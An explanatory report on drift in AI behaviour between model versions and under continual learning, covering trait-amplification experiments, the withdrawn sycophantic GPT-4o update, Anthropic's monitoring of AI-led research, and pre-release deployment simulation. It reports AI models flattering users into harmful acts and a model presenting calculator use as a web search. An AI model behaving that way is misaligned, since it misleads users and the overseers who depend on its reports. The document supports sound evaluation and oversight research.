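# Whether drift between AI model versions is easier to catch than drift from continual learning

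## How AI systems change between versions and while in use

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can change in two ways after their first release. Their developers replace them with newer versions, often several times a year, and some systems also adjust to what they encounter during use. Either process can cause unintended changes in behaviour, known as drift. For example, a new model may flatter its users slightly more than the old one did, or refuse fewer harmful requests. Drift matters for AI safety because most safety testing happens shortly before a release. The question is whether drift between versions is easier to catch than drift in a system that keeps learning after testing.

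### Weights, training and deployment

The models behind these systems are artificial neural networks, very large webs of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the other. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. A snapshot of the weights therefore captures what a model has learned, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn* (2026).

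Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its habit of refusing dangerous requests, comes from these later stages.

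A model stops learning once it is deployed. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. If it seems to remember a user from last week, it is looking up notes in a separate database, much as it would look up a web page. Transformer gives a good reason for this design. If every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training.

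Developers therefore usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it, the sequence given in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Some months later they replace it. A version is a model with one particular set of weights, and the release review is the set of tests and judgements that a developer applies to a candidate version before deploying it. Because the weights are frozen, testers examine the same model that users will later use, and their results stay valid until the next update, when the developer can test again. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, since companies disclose little about how often they update the models they serve.

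### Levels of continual learning

An AI system's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because the system consists of more than its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by where experience causes lasting changes, starting with systems in which it causes none.

A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next, so the same input has the same chance of producing any given output, no matter who enters it or when.

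Earlier turns in a session affect an in-context system's later answers because they are in its context window, the text that the model can work from at one time. This effect ends when the session ends.

A storage-based system can also write to an external store and read from it in later sessions, still without changing its weights. Examples include the memory features of chatbots, the files that coding agents keep for themselves, and document collections that a system searches before it answers.

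In a parameter-based system, experience after deployment changes the system's parameters. In most of the research, these are the weights of the underlying model.

In the paper's notation, z(s, t) is the internal state of a system after turn t of session s, including whatever it holds in context, in storage and in its weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z(s, t), x), which depends on both the state and the input. In a frozen system, z(s, t) equals the starting state z(0, 0) for every s and t, so the distribution varies only with the input. In the other systems, each turn updates the state using the input, the system's output and any feedback, so the same question can get a different answer next month. Copies of one release also become less alike, since each has different users and tasks. Because an answer affects what the user types next,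 the system also has some influence over its future inputs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues apply the term continual learning to everything above the frozen level. Others use it only for changes to the weights, which is what it means from here on unless memory is mentioned. The narrower sense is useful because harmful changes to the weights are harder to undo. Someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but once harmful patterns have entered the weights, the developer has to alter the weights to remove them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judges that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

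Ordinary chatbots and agents rely on both in-context and storage-based learning, so few products are strictly frozen, even though nearly all run on fixed weights. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that over 2026 and 2027 the notes and summaries a model writes for its own later use will become a quite useful substitute for weight changes.

Parameter-based learning is still mostly at the research stage. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend reported in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. The coding company Cursor was already updating its narrower Tab model several times a day. In 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues still described weight changes after deployment as a subject of active research.

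The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old knowledge as its weights adapt to new material. Google researchers have tried to avoid this by dividing the network into parts that change at different speeds. Their Titans design keeps the core model frozen and adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. A later design, Nested Learning, has fast layers that adapt immediately and slow layers that stay stable. The computer scientist Bing Liu told the publication Transformer that this probably just makes the model forget a little less. The test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models are thought to have.

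Opinions differ on how long the obstacle will last. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience. He called forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Another LessWrong essay, *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, argues that the necessary techniques may already be close, which would cause problems for alignment research that assumes frozen weights.

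Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new releases out of their four-part scheme because a release is a deliberate act by the developer, whereas they study adaptation that happens continuously and automatically. That boundary is reasonable for their purposes, but a release also changes the weights, and it can do so partly in response to what happened while the previous version was in use.

### Routes from one version to the next

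Cross-version drift is an unintended change in behaviour that carries over, or builds up, from one version to the next. A deployed model can contribute to it only if something the model did affects how its successor is made, which can happen in several ways.

The loosest feedback loop between model versions runs through the web. People publish articles, code and forum posts that a model wrote or helped to write, and developers later collect some of that text for pretraining. Users tend to post only the answers they like, and readers filter the text further, so what survives carries an implicit reward. The text seldom has a label showing whether a model produced it, or which one.

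User ratings influence later versions more directly. A rating doesn't change the model being rated, but a company can store many ratings and use them to fine-tune the next version before testing and deploying it. The old version influences this training, because users can rate only the answers it wrote.

Developers can also use a model's outputs directly as training examples. They have an existing model write thousands of answers, keep the ones that pass a filter, and train the new model to imitate them. This is cheaper than paying people to write the answers. The new model can also copy any trait in the answers, meaning any measurable tendency such as flattery or caution, whether or not the filter was designed to detect it.

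The remaining route is the work that models do on their successors. A model may grade the answers used in preference training, or decide which documents are good enough to train on. Its judgement then becomes part of the standard that the next model has to meet, even if none of its writing enters the training data. Models also write the software that developers use to build new models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. However, a model that reviews code written by a model from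 the same family may overlook some of the same kinds of mistakes.

In September 2026, Anthropic published estimates of how much of its research Claude was leading. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) presents the figures as a way for the public to see how far AI is building the next version of itself. As of August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters story. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

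IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at its lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model then rated the work on an automation scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. On that scale, "leading" means roughly that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The share of work Claude led had been under 1% in February.

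The 26% is a model's rating of work done by models, so it is less precise than it looks. The steep rise since February is harder to dismiss. The figure also doesn't measure how much of that work affects a successor's behaviour. An agent that repairs a crashed training job probably passes on very little of its own behaviour, while one that designs the reward for the next round of preference training could pass on a lot, and the index counts both as research and development.

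Anthropic monitors what these agents do. IT之家 reports that an automated system screens each action beforehand, and that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. These systems look for dangerous actions, so they may miss a harmless-looking choice of training data that makes the next model slightly more flattering.

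### What "easier to catch" means

Catching drift means noticing the change, finding its cause, and correcting it, all before the drift does harm or the next version inherits it. A developer can succeed at one of these and fail at the next, so it helps to consider each separately in every case.

Noticing drift depends on having something to compare the model with and on someone having thought to measure the trait that changed. A fixed reference, such as an old version or an unchanging standard, will show a slow change that a comparison with last month's model could miss.

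Noticing a change doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. In one case that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, a model kept bringing up goblins because of a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Testers might notice the goblins at once and still not suspect that reward. How easily a cause can be traced varies greatly among the routes above. A developer can keep a list of every example used in fine-tuning, but no comparable record exists of how a habit of phrasing spread across the web.

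To correct an unwanted trait, a developer may go back to an earlier version, remove some of the data and retrain, or train further against the trait. The developer can do any of these without understanding what caused the trait, but the trait may then return in the next round of training.

Developers have two deadlines for catching drift. The first is the altered model's release, when it can begin to harm users. The second is when developers collect training material for the successor, which can then inherit the drift. This may happen while the current version is still in service and before anyone has complained. A fix made between the two deadlines protects the next version but does not help the people already affected.

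### Two opposing views

Those who think cross-version drift is the easier problem point to the gap between training and release. While the weights are fixed, nothing a user says can alter the deployed model. The model can influence later versions only through a training run that the developer controls, followed by a release review. This slow process gives the developer distinct versions to compare. If the new one has picked up a bad trait, the company can hold it back, keep the old one in service and turn to data curation, which means choosing, filtering and weighting the training material differently. A model that learns in use keeps changing after it passes its tests, without a pause for review. It may change differently for each user, and after enough learning the test results no longer describe it.

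Those who disagree think this account is too narrow. A release review examines one candidate, but a widely used model also influences the people who will judge the next candidate and the text that will train it. Users get used to a certain tone and begin to rate answers lower when they lack it. Writers pick up a model's phrasing, which then enters later training data through their work. Standards for what counts as a helpful or suitably cautious answer can shift along with the models, so a new version may match expectations perfectly because the expectations have drifted too. On this view, gradual drift is harder to catch because each release looks much like the one before it and no reviewer has the job of examining the whole series.

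## Whether traits fade or grow when one model's output trains the next

If each model passed on a slightly stronger form of its traits, cross-version drift would build up with every release. To test for this without waiting years for new releases, researchers train a chain of small models, each on text the previous one wrote, and measure whether a trait grows along the chain.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits through chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Most of the traits stayed level or faded, but one kind of preference training made some grow reliably.

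### Copying a trait from model to model

The seven traits range from dangerous to strange. Three of them are sycophancy, misanthropy and hopelessness. The "misalignment" examples were reckless financial advice. A "lucky" model was superstitiously optimistic, a "bliss" model wrote in a gushing, mystical tone, and an "NVIDIA bear" model was pessimistic about the chipmaker's shares.

For each trait, the team fine-tuned an ordinary model, B, on a small set of examples that another language model had written, producing a seed model, M₀. They then asked M₀ for advice on everyday dilemmas and fine-tuned a fresh copy of B on its answers. The new model's answers trained the next fresh copy, and so on, so only text, not weights, passed from one cycle to the next. In symbols, Mⱼ = FT(B, Dⱼ), where FT stands for fine-tuning and Dⱼ is text sampled from Mⱼ₋₁.

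This is restarted training, because every round begins from the same original model. In continued training, each round begins from the latest model, so the weights accumulate the changes from all earlier rounds.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read each model's answers to 12 questions per trait and gave one score from 1 to 100 for how strongly the trait showed and another for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if a model at cycle 4 or later scored at least 15 points higher on the trait than the seed model. They chose 15 points to stay above the judge's random variation, so a steady rise of 10 points would not count.

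In the chat experiments, whether a trait grew depended on small details of the setup. The lucky trait grew over the cycles in a model seeded with 24 examples when each cycle used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples its score dropped to nearly zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets mostly kept the trait stable instead of making it grow more, and with enough data the bliss trait lasted 20 cycles at about the same strength. This is only limited reassurance for developers, because a trait that never grows can still reach every later version.

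A second set of experiments imitated the route through the web. The team gave models a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, let them write whole documents, and trained the next model on the documents. They used four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and three of the traits. Of 270 trials, 12 showed amplification: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for pessimism about NVIDIA. The judge scored the NVIDIA models on general caution, because the team thought pessimism about one company was too narrow to survive many cycles.

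Reruns suggest that the rate of about 4% does not quite apply separately to each of the hundreds of traits that a commercial model has, though it would still matter if it did. Roe and colleagues used new random numbers to repeat cases from the chat experiments in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns with the same seed model, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the seed model.

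The second figure makes growth look less reliable than it was. The team had deliberately used the fewest seed examples that would instil each trait, and for hopelessness two extra examples could move a model from the 5% mark to the 40% mark. Many retrained seed models therefore never picked up the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. Results also differed greatly between traits. With the original seed model, luckiness grew in none of 20 reruns, whereas hopelessness grew in 36 of 60. So hopelessness grew fairly dependably once a model had it, which nobody could have predicted from the luckiness runs.

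When a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent. Lucky models produced strings of emojis, and hopeless ones kept repeating the same apology. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since no company would release such a model. Their sycophancy runs are less reassuring because the amplified models stayed fluent on the surface, even as they fell into stock phrases of praise and congratulated people for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards. A developer who relied on broken language as a warning sign could miss sycophancy, which is the trait users are most likely to enjoy.

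### Preference training that continues from the latest model

The reliable growth came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. It trains the model on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called β controls how strongly DPO penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, which in these experiments was the model each round started from.

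Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original one, which imitates users who consistently prefer the newest version. When each round also started from the latest model, lucky and bliss scores rose across a wide range of settings, in some runs almost to the maximum. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. The lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original.

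When the team restarted each round from the original model, most of the growth disappeared. The only exception was the setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, where scores stopped rising after the second round.

Training that restarts from the original model has to recreate the whole distance to the latest one, while the penalty pulls it back towards the original. It tends to get about as far as it did last time. If training instead continues from the latest model, that model becomes the new reference, and the penalty applies only to movement away from it. Nothing limits the total distance from the original, so small pushes in the same direction add up.

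Continuing from the latest model was not enough by itself to make traits grow. Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting it, and found no amplification. That makes sense, because imitation rewards a model for matching the text, not for exaggerating its traits. Traits grew reliably only when training pushed the model in one direction and the weights kept the effect of earlier pushes. Hopelessness was again an exception. In the chat experiments, it grew in about as many reruns with restarts as without them, and neither setup used preference training.

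Continued DPO also did less damage to coherence. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although the models' sentences became much shorter. It was the only setting in the study where a model could become much more biased and still seem to work.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the results of restarted and continued training can differ. Suppose the starting model scores 20 points higher on some trait than the original model. If each new model under restarted training keeps 80% of that excess, it falls to about 6.6 points after five generations. If each round of continued training adds 5 points, the excess rises to 45 after five rounds. Someone who compared each continued version only with its predecessor would see five small changes, each of which could pass for noise. Comparing the third version with the starting model would show a 15-point rise.

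The experiments have several limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The preference runs used a model with 4 billion parameters, and even the largest model in the chat runs had only 70 billion. The training sets were small, the questions were single-turn, and the measurement was noisy because it relied on 12 questions scored by an AI judge. The seed examples were extreme, and no human text diluted the model's output in later cycles. Both choices probably made traits more likely to grow, which makes the mostly negative results from plain copying more convincing.

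Larger models could instead be more vulnerable. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that continued self-training with a small, harmless-looking cue eroded safe behaviour, more severely in larger models. They trained the models by imitation rather than on preference pairs, but the cue had a constant influence on training.

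### How selection acts as a reward

In their copying experiments, Roe and colleagues passed on ordinary samples of a model's output, but users mostly share the answers they like. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when only the good outputs reach the next model.

In one experiment, researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Rovers it schedules the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid without trapping them in corners. A program checked every plan and discarded those that failed. The researchers combined the remaining plans with those from earlier generations, kept the shortest plan for each puzzle, and trained the next generation on the result. The filtering simulated users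 who share only the answers that worked.

| Domain | Solved by the base model | Solved by generation 5 | Increase | Solved in all three runs, base model and generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | 196% | 5 and 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 401% | 1 and 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 196% | 9 and 60 |

The solved counts are averages over three runs. The percentages are large partly because the base model solved so few puzzles, and the fifth generation still failed most of them. But the improvement went beyond tidier formatting. In Blocksworld, the base model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

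Most of the gain came from the filter. When the team trained without it, the fifth generation solved 79.3 Blocksworld puzzles, about half as many as the filtered version, despite learning from 4,017 examples instead of 356.

Corrêa and colleagues then proved that this process is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. Their proof uses REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an output more likely in proportion to its reward. It updates the model's weights in proportion to the average of R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving output y for input x, R is the reward, and ∇ log π is the change to the weights that would make y more likely.

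The first proposition covers outputs from the current model. If the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, invalid outputs contribute nothing to the average REINFORCE update. That update equals the update for imitating the valid outputs, multiplied by the share of outputs that are valid. Supervised fine-tuning on the valid outputs therefore moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE.

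The second proposition adds successful outputs from older models. The equivalence still holds if each old output is weighted according to how likely the older model was to write it compared with the current one. The third proposition, which follows from the second, is that releasing a model, keeping its good outputs and training the next model on them is a special case of reinforcement learning.

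The reward in this process is implicit, but it has the same effect on the weights as one a developer designed. Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could work against safety training. If people tended to share answers in which a model had ignored one of its restrictions, that would act as a reward for ignoring restrictions. Their experiments measured only planning, with a checker that never made a mistake, so their warning is based on the mathematics, not on an observed loss of safety.

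An earlier theoretical result shows how this pressure builds up. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, started from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains pictures that users picked in this way. In the theory, a user chooses picture x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is how much users like it. If users choose from a great many pictures and each new model reproduces the chosen ones perfectly, then

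pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)),

where pₜ(x) is the probability that generation t produces x. After t rounds, the original probability has picked up a factor of exp(t · r(x)). Ordinary preference training also multiplies probabilities by a factor of this kind, but its β term keeps the model close to its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of selection correspond to setting β to 1/t, so the tie to the original model weakens with every round.

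This can happen quickly, even if no user asks for the trait. If one answer in ten is exuberant and users are twice as likely to post an exuberant answer as a plain one, the odds of an exuberant answer start at 1 to 9 and double with each generation. After five generations the odds are 32 to 9, so 78% of the answers are exuberant.

Human-made data slows the process. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if every training round includes some of this data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the best model of that data, although the average reward still ends up above its starting level. The effect of selection is harder to predict when several models learn from each other's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) reports earlier work showing that this interaction can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of users' choices. The paper also accounts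 for users' tastes changing in response to the models, which the simpler theories leave out.

### When restarting is not enough

In their main text, Corrêa and colleagues describe each generation as a fine-tuned version of the previous one. According to their appendix, however, they fine-tuned the base model afresh each time, on the successful plans from all earlier generations. If the appendix is correct, performance at least tripled under restarted training, the method that removed most of the growth in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments.

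The two results are compatible because copying alone tends to preserve or weaken a trait, while selection can strengthen it even if each new model starts from fresh weights. In the restarted DPO runs, the chosen answers were ordinary samples from the latest model, with no selection for the trait. A new model that copied them perfectly would show the trait only as strongly as its predecessor, and in practice some of the trait is lost in copying. The planning filter removed failures, so each training set was better than the average output of the models that produced it.

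To see both forces at once with the earlier invented numbers, suppose each restarted model keeps 80% of its predecessor's excess trait and selection then adds 5 points. Starting from zero, the excess rises to 5, 9, 12.2, 14.8 and 16.8 points over five generations, and eventually levels off at 25, where the loss and the gain cancel out. The planning results follow a similar pattern, with large gains in the first three generations and smaller ones later. Restarting limits the drift in the invented example, but that limit could still be too high.

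How the filter selects text also matters more than how much it removes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations, restarting from the same base model each time. They kept all the generated text in one condition, a random 70% in another, and in a third the 70% that another model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions. They then measured how consistently the form of a sentence matched its meaning. With no filter, the score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Filtering for usefulness kept the score up, but discarding a random 30% of the text did not.

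Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Roe and colleagues' experiments. The closest independent comparison of restarted and continued training, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), is less reassuring about plain copying. It used a half-billion-parameter model and about 28,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions. Over five rounds, the model wrote new biographies, and the team trained the next round's model on them. They measured how unevenly each model recognised the professions of men and women.

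When the model completed the openings of real biographies, this gender gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 under continued training and to 17.9 under restarted training, even though no filter favoured bias. After the first round of continued training, the gap had already reached 15.8, while the model's score on a broad knowledge test had hardly changed.

When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, however, restarted training ended with a larger gap (18.9) than continued training (13.5). The gap under continued training peaked at 18.8 in the second round, then fell as the model got worse, and by the end the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. Continued training usually makes bias worse, but a badly damaged model can look less biased because it has stopped working.

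One likely reason the results differ is that Roe and colleagues implanted the traits they studied, whereas the gender stereotypes were already in the original model. Guo and colleagues draw on iterated learning, the study of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A central result in that field is that a chain of imperfect learners drifts towards whatever the learners were inclined to believe before they saw any data. Under restarted training, those inclinations are the original model's habits. The chain tends to lose a lucky persona because it is foreign to the original model, whereas the original model's tendency to stereotype influences every round.

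This can't be the whole explanation, because the original model had a gap of only 10.3 before it saw any biographies, and a simple drift back towards that model would have stopped at that figure. Generated text also tends to lose rare cases first. In biographies, those may include people whose gender is unusual for their profession, and losing them would widen the gap. Political bias also seems to grow. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which it increased over repeated cycles, even when they controlled for model collapse, the general loss of quality and variety that comes from training on model output.

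Future experiments will need better controls to separate the effect of model-written data from the effect of extra training. In continued training, each model has had more training than the one before, which can itself change behaviour. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) controls for this by running a second chain from the same starting model with the same amount of training, but on fresh human-made text. Any difference between the two chains must then come from the model-written data.

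### Whether developers restart between releases

Companies disclose little about which method they use. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, which describes five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Each update involved new post-training. To post-train a model, OpenAI takes a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning with several sources of reward.

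That sounds much more like restarted training than continued training. Base models seem to last for several releases. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the first model since GPT-4.5 for which the company had fully retrained the base, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. The releases in between presumably used an older base. Neither source rules out that some weights carried over from one round of post-training to the next, and other companies may work differently.

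Even a complete restart resets only the weights, so earlier models can still influence the new one through example answers, user ratings and, when the company trains a new base model, the web text it collects. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, the original model stayed the same throughout and predated the implanted trait. But a commercial developer's next base model may already have some of the trait before post-training begins.

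Real model families therefore probably resemble the planning experiment more than the copying one, because the weights start afresh but selected outputs from earlier models carry over. This somewhat supports the view that drift between versions is easier to catch, since the influence has to pass through training data that the developer can examine. It also means that developers can't count on unwanted traits to fade, because selection can bring a trait back after every restart if users or graders keep favouring it.

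Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. Restarting at that limit discards useful changes along with harmful ones, but Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that well-chosen data can preserve much of the progress if the developer has kept that data. For a model that learns in use, restarting would mean discarding what it had learned from its users or storing enough of their interactions to teach it again.

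## What testing before release catches and misses

Testing before release can catch an unwanted trait that survived training before it reaches users. Its success depends largely on what the testers measure and which older model they compare the candidate with. The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### How OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o

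OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed models before release at the time. In offline evaluations, staff ran each candidate model on stored questions about mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and treated the scores as a rough guide to how useful the model would be. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", which depended partly on the tester's taste.

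OpenAI's safety testers mainly check whether the model would help a malicious user do harm, and how it answers people who ask about subjects such as suicide. A bad result can block the release. OpenAI has also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. For its most advanced models, it also tests whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and brings in people who try to make the model misbehave.

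If the candidate looks promising, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their ratings, usage and side-by-side choices with those for the existing model.

A candidate model could do well in every part of the pre-release review and still flatter people more than its predecessor did, because no part specifically measured flattery.

### The sycophantic update

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

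The offline scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release review. Despite the vague unease of a few experts, OpenAI released the model because the scores and A/B results were good.

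OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new model flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

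A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test mostly measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked. A model that has learned to exploit one kind of rating in training will pass a test that uses the same kind.

OpenAI noticed the fault quickly, about three days after the rollout began, partly because the change was large and sudden.

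The company was less certain about the cause. Its early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. In some cases the memory feature made the sycophancy worse. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not describe testing it by retraining the model without the new reward.

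Correction was the strongest part of the response, because a complete earlier version of GPT-4o was ready to go back into service. However, a rollback removes only what the latest update added, so any sycophancy the model had picked up in earlier updates remained in the restored version.

OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy before release. It is less clear whether it did so before collecting training material for a successor. Users rated the sycophantic model's answers for several days, and restoring the old weights does not delete those ratings. OpenAI does not say whether it kept them out of later training.

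People who consider drift between versions the easier problem would expect the quick recovery. The failure to catch the fault before release fits the opposing view better, because the users who helped judge the candidate had the same preferences that helped cause the fault.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review, invite some users to try models early, and announce even subtle updates. A sycophancy test should catch the next sycophantic model, but it will do little to catch a trait nobody has thought to test for.

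### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which describes a method that relies less on guessing what might go wrong. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the candidate model write the next answer. An automated auditor searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the familiar kinds. The resulting rates forecast how often the familiar kinds will occur after release, and the company can check these forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic.

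The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the software after the model's release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployment with the company's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the existing tests did so in 7, close to chance. Difficult prompts can show that a model is able to misbehave, but they are a poor guide to how often it will. The simulation's median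 error across all its forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

The simulation did less well against the much simpler method of assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-5.4's similarity to its predecessor, which made "no change" a good guess. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the categories that matter for drift, but a reviewer can't tell beforehand which ones they will be.

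The largest miss involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a company can fix its test software more easily than it can predict how people will use a new model.

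Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find a trait nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the auditor found it when the team later simulated that release. But this is a single, fairly common fault, and the test was run in hindsight.

The method might well have exposed the sycophantic GPT-4o, because ordinary conversations give a model plenty of chances to flatter. The auditor would still have needed to recognise the flattery as a fault. The simulation also replaces only one answer per conversation, so it could miss a model that becomes more agreeable over many turns. However, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. Rare failures are a firmer limit, as OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

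Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and websites, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The team therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When they gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, an AI judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. In these simulations GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI went on to release it, which shows that a developer may accept a decline that a review detects.

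### Telling drift from chance

Language models usually answer the same question a little differently each time, so an unchanged model tested twice will rarely get identical scores. A reviewer comparing two versions needs to know whether the gap between their scores is larger than this variation.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat the question as a series of bets. A baseline model and the current model answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for some trait, such as toxicity. A small neural network studies the scores so far and bets on how the next pair will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt the test multiplies this wealth by

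[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε),

where b and b′ are the scores of the baseline and current models, φ is the function that the network has learned, and ε is the amount of change that the auditor will tolerate.

If the two models differ by no more than ε, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who accepts false alarms 5% of the time can therefore report a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop early when a change is obvious, without pushing the false alarm rate above 5%. Doing this in an ordinary significance test would produce too many false alarms.

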